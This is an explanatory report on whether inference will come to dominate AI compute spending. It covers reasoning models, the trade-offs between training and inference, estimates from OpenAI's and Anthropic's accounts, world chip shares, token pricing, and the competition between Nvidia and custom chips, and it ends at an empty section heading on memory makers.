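# Will inference compute come to dominate AI compute spending, and who gains from it?

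## What counts as inference, and why did reasoning models raise demand for it?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to turn text into more text. Developers set the weights by training, which means running enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training and inference run on largely the same chips, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between the two. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Since then many executives and analysts have said that inference will take most of the spending on AI computing.

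Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. Comparisons with training compute often go wrong over what "training" includes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate the final training run, which produces a released model, from the work that leads up to it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and models that are never released. R&D compute includes both. They estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

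"Inference will dominate" can be a claim about one model's lifetime, one company's whole compute bill, or all the AI chips in the world, and the answers can differ widely. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a final training run, $9 billion on experiments and unreleased models, and $1.2 billion on serving the result to customers. Inference takes 55% of that model's lifetime compute and 11% of the company's. The worldwide share could be higher than the company's, because many providers only serve models that others have trained and released. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) makes the lifetime claim when it states, as background to its main topic, that cumulative inference costs have become comparable to initial training costs, or in some cases larger.

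### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In prefill, the first stage of inference, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of those tokens, so the speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate. Prefill also fills the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt later.

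In the next stage, decode, the model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text because later tokens depend on it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again but does only a little arithmetic with each, so the limit is now how fast memory can deliver them. For the open model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times more data per arithmetic operation than prefill.

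Erdil gives the simplest version of this as a formula for one chip and short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the bytes each one occupies, B is the bytes memory delivers per second, b is the number of users the chip serves at once, and C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The left term is the time to read the weights, and the right term is the time to do the calculations.

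An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes and performs about 989 trillion operations a second. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user's next token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip with a single user therefore leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. It could serve about 295 users in the same 4.8 milliseconds, at 1/295 of the cost each. This is why providers batch requests, and why a busy service is much cheaper per token than a quiet one.

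Batching has limits because every user's text needs its own key-value cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reading those caches stays bound by memory however large the batch. The division between prefill and decode also holds only under typical conditions. According to *SPAD* (2025), large batches can shift decode towards the arithmetic limit, and very short or very long prompts can shift prefill towards the memory limit.

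A reasoning model generates all its intermediate steps during decode. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that these long sequences of "thought" tokens delay the answer and strain memory, since the cache grows with every token. Reasoning therefore adds work to the stage that uses the chip's arithmetic capacity least efficiently. As a result, inference's share of compute looks smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours or dollars, and a figure for that share is hard to interpret without its unit.

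### What o1 showed, and what followed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for attempts that score better. A chart in the post plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily with more training compute. It also rose steadily with more compute per question after training, an effect called inference scaling.

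GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. On programming problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, which was above the gold-medal threshold. Even with a single attempt per puzzle, o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*.

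Soon after o1 launched, Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, called compute per question a different dimension for scaling, "so far pretty untapped", in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He said the ceiling for AI was much higher than people had appreciated, but granted that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer. In 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he expected thinking time to go from three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks. He said the obstacles were cost and time, since an experiment on a model that thinks for three weeks takes three weeks.

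The philosopher Toby Ord thought people were misreading OpenAI's chart of o1's performance. He wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line against a logarithmic axis means compute has to grow exponentially to keep progress constant, and that brute-force repetition produces the same pattern. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how much better o1 was than brute force. o1's successor, o3, did far better on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3.

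Ord reads the chart correctly, but despite his deflationary tone, his reading gives a reason to expect higher demand for inference. If each step up in quality multiplies the compute per question, customers who want the next step will need much more inference. It is still unclear how many of them will pay for it.

Brown's forecast about thinking time has held up. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) said that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model for hours, while the software that now coordinates models on long tasks runs for days or weeks. A ChatGPT query without reasoning had cost less than a penny. Brown works for a company that sells inference, though users can easily see for themselves that models work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with more tokens than published evaluations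 usually allow. Newer generations usually scored higher at the large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so demand for tokens seems to grow as models improve.

Looser evidence comes from Epoch AI, the research institute Denain and Wu write for. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the institute's index of model capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began five months before o1's release, however, and would reflect better training as well as longer answers. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them, though new users also contribute to that growth.

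Efficiency gains work against this increase in demand. Brown told Latent Space that models were also getting more done with the same amount of thinking, which he considered very underappreciated. Models are using more inference on each hard question and less on each easy one, so the net effect on demand depends on what people choose to ask.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training than GPT-4.5

Reasoning also changed training. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then post-train it, a stage that includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models had until recently used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still match the old performance. Epoch AI illustrates this with its own round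 numbers, comparing $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and the same $2 million.

Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that size would have needed more experiments and data than OpenAI had, and the company was under pressure from competitors. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

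OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections reported by The Information, even though the final training run shrank. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably needing more than GPT-4.5. Post-training had been growing much faster than pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that this has to end, because once reasoning training takes up a large part of total training compute, it can grow no faster than the total, which grows about fourfold a year.

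### Trading training against inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works out how a company should divide its compute if it can reach the same quality with more training or with more inference. If ten times more training compute (T) lets the company serve the same users equally well with 10^m times less inference compute (I), then I = K / T^m, where K is a constant that depends on how much people use the model and how good it has to be. Total compute, T + K / T^m, is lowest when T = m × I, which makes inference's share of the total 1/(1 + m).

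Take a company that starts with 10 units of training and 1,000 of inference:

| | Training | Inference | Total | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 99% |
| Best split if m = 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Best split if m = 2 | 58 | 29 | 88 | 33% |

With m = 1, the company spends about a fifth as much, and its users notice no difference. K cancels out of the formula for the share. If usage grows a hundredfold and m is 1, the best response is to raise training and inference tenfold each, which keeps the split even, so more usage alone doesn't make inference dominate in this model. For inference to outweigh training ten to one, m would have to be 0.1 or less.

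Epoch AI takes its evidence from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimated how far various techniques can trade training compute against inference compute. Training a smaller model on more text can use up to about 16 times more training compute and cut inference compute by a factor of about five, which gives an average m of roughly 0.6 and an inference share of 63%. Sampling many answers and keeping the best gives an m of 1.5 to 2, depending on how hard it is to check an answer, and an inference share of 33% to 41%.

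*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later check by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives a similar result. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, or an m of 1.2 when measured in tokens. (MIRI's text gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which its token counts don't support.) The m would be lower when measured in compute, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token.

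Developers can plan for the trade-off in advance. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models. They found that a developer who knows it will sample many answers per question does best to train a much smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. All of their models had fewer than a billion weights, and they counted a question as solved if any one of the answers was right, which overstates the benefit of sampling when it is hard to check which answer is right.

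The most serious gap in Epoch AI's model is the limited range of the trade-off, which Epoch AI itself calls the most likely way for its conclusion to fail. Suppose the company above faces 100,000 units of inference instead of 1,000, and its only way to reduce that is to train a smaller model for longer. Pushed to its limit, that technique leaves about 160 units of training and 20,000 of inference, so inference still takes 99% of the total. Combining techniques extends the range, but if demand grows beyond it, inference can still dominate.

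The model also leaves out experiments. If R&D compute is ten times the final run, and inference equals the final run, then inference is only an eleventh of the company's total. The model also assumes that developers know future demand when they choose T. In practice they commit to a training run first, so inference's share of compute will be higher than planned if demand is unexpectedly strong and lower if it is weak. The memory limit on decode can make a unit of inference cost more than a unit of training, but the same algebra still gives inference 1/(1 + m) of the spending, with a smaller share of the FLOP.

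### Work that fits both labels

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that consists largely of inference. To improve a model on a mathematics problem, a developer has it generate many complete answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights towards the better ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, sampled 16 answers per question in training, according to Brown. The model generates each one token by token, just as it would for a customer, so Denain and Wu assume that this kind of training uses chips less fully than pre-training does. Synthetic data is also hard to classify. If a large model generates the text that a small one learns from, it's unclear whether the cost of training the large model should count towards the cost of the small one.

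Coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, are a newer, fast-growing case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. OpenAI valued this usage at customer prices, which probably overstates its own cost. Still, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the researchers' spending on these agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. Whether this growth counts as inference or R&D depends on whether an analyst classifies chips by what they are running or by what the company wants from them.

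## How large is inference's share now, and where is it heading?

Before chatbots, inference probably used more computing power than training. OpenAI wrote in *AI and Compute* (2018) that most of the compute used for neural networks at the time went to inference. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in a 2022 paper on machine learning's carbon footprint that inference made up about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that 70% of the power capacity of Meta's AI systems went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. Much of this inference came from models that ranked posts, chose advertisements or translated text for very large numbers of users.

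In February 2024 Nvidia estimated that about 40% of its data-center revenue over the previous year had come from inference. Nvidia doesn't control what customers do with its chips, and it had an interest in showing that demand would outlast the rush to train models. The estimate also leaves out chips that Google designs for itself.

These figures can't be read as a trend, because they measure energy, power capacity and revenue in different fleets of chips. Still, inference seems to have used more compute than training until companies began buying chips in bulk to train generative models. If inference takes most AI compute today, that is more a return to its earlier position than a new development.

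### What the companies' accounts show

Companies sort compute by purpose in their accounts, so inference for a researcher's coding agent counts as R&D. On that basis, R&D has been the larger cost at most AI developers whose figures are known.

Inference made up about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the research cost to $2 billion and total R&D compute to $5 billion. Assuming three years would lower inference's share to 23%. The documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024.

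Only about $500 million of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to final training runs. The company spent more than three times that on inference, but less than half as much on inference as on R&D compute overall. The 2024 claim that inference had overtaken training is therefore true only if training means the final runs for released models, not all R&D compute.

The best evidence for OpenAI in 2025 comes from leaked audited accounts. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of the industry's finances, published figures from them that the Financial Times verified. His *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* lists what OpenAI paid Microsoft under each accounting heading. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic draw on reporting by The Information, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) covers the first half of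 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025, all suppliers | about half | about half | about 50% | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
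| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 36% | Zitron, from audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third of $8.9 billion | under 33% | Downing, from the share-sale filing |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Epoch AI, from the prospectus |
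| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Epoch AI, from the prospectus |

Inference's share is low at the Chinese companies partly because they had few customers. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the period and Z.ai $27 million. Z.ai also releases the weights of its models, and when other companies run those models, the inference spending appears in those companies' accounts. Most of MiniMax's R&D spending, like OpenAI's, went to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of it, excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models.

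### Reconciling the two figures for OpenAI

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The payments to Microsoft show a 64% to 36% split.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI also rents chips from other companies, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. For its total spending on inference and R&D compute to be equal, it would have had to buy about $4.5 billion more inference than R&D compute from them. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), again using press reports, gives OpenAI's total cloud spending in 2025 as $16.3 billion. That is less than the $17.2 billion Microsoft alone received, so the two sets of figures can't be based on the same definitions.

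A company can book the cost of serving free users as marketing, and most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing. But OpenAI's marketing payments to Microsoft came to only $527 million, and counting all of that as inference raises inference's share to 38%.

The accounting categories may explain more. "Cost of revenue" can include expenses other than chips. According to press accounts, OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. If the $6.05 billion includes that payment, inference was only about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI bought from Microsoft. Counting reinforcement learning and researchers' agents as inference would raise that share.

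The audited accounts deserve more weight than press reports. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, well below its R&D payments to Microsoft alone. Inference could have matched R&D only if OpenAI booked as marketing several billion dollars of inference that it bought from other suppliers for free users. That is possible, since its total marketing expense was $5.73 billion, but it seems more likely that inference made up somewhat under half of its compute spending.

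Both figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them at that upper limit would raise inference's share from 36% to 49% under one figure, and from 50% to 60% under the other. It is debatable whether they belong in the total. OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue until the companies renegotiated in April 2026, but it couldn't move those chips to research. Anthropic's figures do include the equivalent chips, roughly 10% of its compute, because Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on other companies' clouds.

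### Anthropic's sales grew faster than its inference bill

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". For 2025, it took revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which leaves $2.7 billion in costs, and counted all of that as inference compute. If the $2.7 billion includes other costs of serving customers, the true inference figure is lower.

In the first half of 2026, less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers, down from about 40% in 2025. Revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so inference's share should have jumped if it simply followed sales. At an annual rate, inference spending was at most slightly more than double its 2025 level. If R&D accounts for the rest of the bill, spending on R&D compute nearly tripled.

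The figures for the two periods come from different sources and may use different definitions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But they show no sign of the rise we would expect from the usual argument, even though demand grew most sharply at Anthropic. The company was earning far more from each dollar of compute than before, and it seems to have spent much of the difference on research.

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on "compute and infrastructure" from July to September 2026, more than in the previous six months combined. That figure includes spending beyond serving customers, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that it equaled 58% of revenue. Anthropic attributed the higher ratio mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, for which it paid more than usual. If it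 rented those chips mostly to meet customer demand, inference's share of compute spending will have risen faster than its share of chips.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how the company divides its compute. This is one of three measures that the paper says the public should be able to follow and outside evaluators will monitor. During July 13–20, 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of R&D compute, so they don't show how much compute went to customers.

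### Most of the world's AI chips work for someone else

OpenAI and Anthropic could use most of their compute for R&D even if most of the world's AI compute goes to inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

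Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The median estimates in its chip users explorer add up to about 6.1 million for the five developers. The world total depends on how long buyers take to install new chips. If they take one quarter after sale, about 16 million were in operation and the five developers used 38% of them. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were in operation and the five used 51%. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both also use AI chips in their older businesses.

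The rest of the world's AI chips are put to many different uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as Instagram. Some of the remainder goes to smaller developers, image and video generators, biology, robotics and companies running open models.

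A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

world share of inference = f × a + (1 − f) × b

This estimate assumes that the five developers have 38% of the world's AI compute and use 40% of it for inference, which is near the middle of the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. No one has measured inference's share of compute everywhere else, and the only old figure that fits even loosely is Meta's 70%. Using that figure, inference's share of the world's AI compute comes to 59%. Inference could well have taken most of the world's AI compute in 2025, then, while R&D took most of the compute at the leading American developers. If inference's share elsewhere was 50%, the world figure falls to 46%.

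### Do the forecasts hold up?

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in November 2025 that inference would take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. With f and a as above, two-thirds requires inference to take 83% of all the compute outside the five developers. That is high but not absurd, given how constantly recommender systems run. Someone at CES, the January 2026 electronics show, claimed an 80:20 split in favor of inference. Even if all the outside compute went to inference, its total share would be below 80%, so the claim doesn't fit the company figures as a description of the present. Inference could reach 80% only if the leading developers also moved heavily towards it.

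Both forecasts come from an industry that would benefit from the shift. Deloitte advises companies on AI spending, and CES exhibitors sell hardware for running models.

Executives of the companies that build the data centers have been less exact. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2025 that inference would make up the overwhelming majority of future AI costs, because customers train models occasionally and use them all the time. He gave no percentage or date, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the forecast because it sells chips and cloud services for inference. Google's disclosure about its cloud business divides compute by customer, not between training and inference. Capital spending is hard to divide between the two because a company can buy a chip for training and use it for inference a year later.

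Epoch AI's trade-off model gives the best split between training and inference, but no date for reaching it. Its outlook is about who will hold the compute, which also affects inference's share. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and grew at OpenAI's pace while the total kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

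Such consolidation could lower inference's worldwide share even if no company changed how it used its chips, because compute would move from companies that mostly run models to companies that mostly develop them. In the formula, raising f from 38% to 60% while keeping a and b the same lowers the result from 59% to 52%.

There are signs of that movement. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. Anthropic has rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

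AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the leading developers would gain share. Its forecast of total compute has also been close so far. It projected 2.25-fold annual growth from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, which implies roughly 19 million at the end of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Once the leading developers hold most of the world's compute, however, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

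The harder question is what the leading developers will do with their chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason for R&D to keep pace. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and compute stays fixed, progress rises by only 46%, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. Each additional unit of R&D compute also becomes 46% more valuable. A company whose models speed up its research therefore has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

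Serving customers competes with other uses for the same chips, and it brings in revenue immediately. But AI use can grow without inference taking a larger share of compute, because hardware is improving faster at inference than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies could therefore have served over four times as much agent work with the same fraction of their chips. Inference's share has to rise only if demand grows faster than that, and Emberson and Sevilla's estimates suggest it might.

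The evidence from individual companies shows no clear trend. At OpenAI, inference's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to between a third and a half in 2025. At Anthropic, it appears to have fallen in early 2026. A worldwide share somewhat above half is plausible today, but forecasts of 80% or more depend on the leading developers putting a smaller share of their new compute into research.

### Electricity projections don't answer the question

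The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their use in 2024. It separated servers with specialized AI chips from ordinary ones but did not divide the projection into training and inference.

Capacity figures for individual developers, whether their own or outside forecasts, also don't separate chips serving customers from chips running experiments. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. A developer with 12 gigawatts running at full power all year would use about 105 terawatt-hours before cooling, a ninth of the agency's projection for 2030.

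## Who gains if inference grows?

More inference doesn't necessarily bring more revenue to the companies that supply it, because token prices keep falling. This worried investors on January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, a record one-day loss at the time.

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek had also estimated that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million. Investors reasoned that if good models were this cheap to train and run, AI companies would need far fewer chips. The argument about training was weak because the $5.6 million left out experiments, which usually cost much more than the final run.

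Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was among those who answered with the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because cheaper power found new uses. Nadella expected AI use to grow in the same way as AI became more efficient. Microsoft sells AI computing, so he had an interest in investors believing this.

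### When do cheaper tokens raise spending?

When the price per token falls tenfold, spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. For example, if a customer buys a million tokens for $10 and the price then drops to $1 per million, the customer would spend $5 on 5 million tokens, $10 on 10 million, and $30 on 30 million.

Whether chipmakers gain depends on how much computing each token takes rather than on its price. A price war between model companies can lower those companies' revenue and still raise demand for chips, because customers use more tokens and each one takes as much computing as before.

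Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but spending still rose. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Both companies' compute bills also multiplied. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the investors who sold Nvidia because they expected chip demand to shrink were wrong.

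That doesn't prove Nadella's explanation, however. Customers rarely keep buying the same performance as its price falls. They move to newer models, which cost more and write longer answers, so the average price they pay has fallen less. You and Bye also suggest that coding agents drove much of the growth after reaching a critical level of ability in late 2025. In that case, customers spent more because they could buy something better, and price cuts alone might not sustain spending if progress slowed.

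Price cuts played a larger part in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic fought for market share. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work. Ramp mainly has data on its own customers, so this may not hold for the whole market.

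Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct test. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, yet it still rose by $5.4 billion, so everything else, chiefly heavier use, must have added about $6 billion. Growth in use easily outweighed the price cuts. But the cuts were only about 5% of the previous quarter's revenue, so growth in use had much less to offset than it would after a tenfold fall in price.

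Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that reasoning and agents required easily 100 times more computation than the industry had expected a year earlier. He multiplied two factors: a reasoning model generates about ten times as many tokens, and it has to generate them ten times faster to keep users from waiting.

The second factor is doubtful. Producing ten times the tokens in the same time takes ten times the computing capacity, and speed adds to that only where a provider must serve fewer users per chip to achieve it. Quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown less than fivefold since Huang spoke. Sales understate the growth in use, because chips now do more work per unit of arithmetic than they did then. Huang was right that reasoning would raise demand, but his company sells the chips, and the sales record doesn't support his figure.

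### Custom chips against Nvidia

A custom chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is designed by or for a single large buyer. Designing one costs a large fixed sum, which the buyer recovers by paying less per chip than Nvidia charges. If a design costs $1 billion and saves $10,000 per chip, the buyer breaks even at 100,000 chips.

A specialized chip is a safer bet for serving customers than for research. A large provider can roughly predict how many requests it will get, and it runs the same few models for months, so chip designers can leave out features those models don't need. Researchers keep changing how models work, so a chip designed around last year's experiments may be poorly suited to this year's.

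Google has more than enough volume. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. At that pace, it ships 100,000 in less than two weeks. The chips' combined computing power grew faster, doubling to about 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* reports that Google has also sped up its design work, going from a new TPU every two years to two in one year.

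Google and its customers also train models on TPUs, so inference doesn't account for all of this growth. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a clearer sign because OpenAI built it for inference. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the chip beat current Nvidia products on several measures. These results are OpenAI's own, and it has an incentive to report good ones because a credible alternative helps it bargain with Nvidia.

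Nvidia's main defense is software. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 393 recorded coding-agent sessions and ran on more than 1,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. On one large DeepSeek model, AMD's MI355X had matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar. After August 21, 2026, the B200 was ahead, purely because programmers had improved its software.

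The gap was much wider on GLM 5.3, another Chinese model. At 150 tokens per second per user, Nvidia was up to five times more cost-efficient when both companies' chips ran the same open-source software. Nvidia would have been cheaper per token even if AMD had given its chips away, because operators still pay for power and buildings. AMD did better with its own software and beat Nvidia's most expensive systems at some speeds, but SemiAnalysis says most AI labs don't want to use that software because it lacks too many features.

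This is only indirect evidence about custom chips such as Google's TPUs. AMD has to support whatever models its customers choose, whereas Google can tune its software for a few models of its own. SemiAnalysis had not yet tested TPUs, so its results don't show whether Nvidia's chips beat TPUs, their strongest rival.

Nvidia also sells whole racks in which fast links let 72 chips work together. The racks did well on the DeepSeek model, which is too large to serve efficiently on a few chips. On the smaller MiniMax M3, ordinary Nvidia servers did more work per dollar than the racks, partly because the software that assigns requests to the racks' chips became a bottleneck. The racks are therefore an advantage for the largest models, but not for all inference.

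The flexibility of Nvidia chips may be worth more than the lower cost of custom ones. Their owner can move them from research to serving customers and back, or rent them to almost anyone. A custom chip is cheaper only if its owner can keep it busy, so Nvidia has the advantage unless demand is steady.

Nvidia has hedged against specialized hardware. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a startup whose inference chips hold a model's weights in very fast on-chip memory. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia. The deal gave Nvidia much of what a takeover would have, though the license is non-exclusive and Groq remained an independent company. The announcement didn't include a price, but CNBC reported about $20 billion.

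Raw arithmetic capacity is becoming a poorer guide to the value of any manufacturer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that each unit of the world's arithmetic capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Buyers therefore need less computing power for the same work, so chipmakers depend on very fast growth in demand for agents.

### Memory makers gain from either kind of chip

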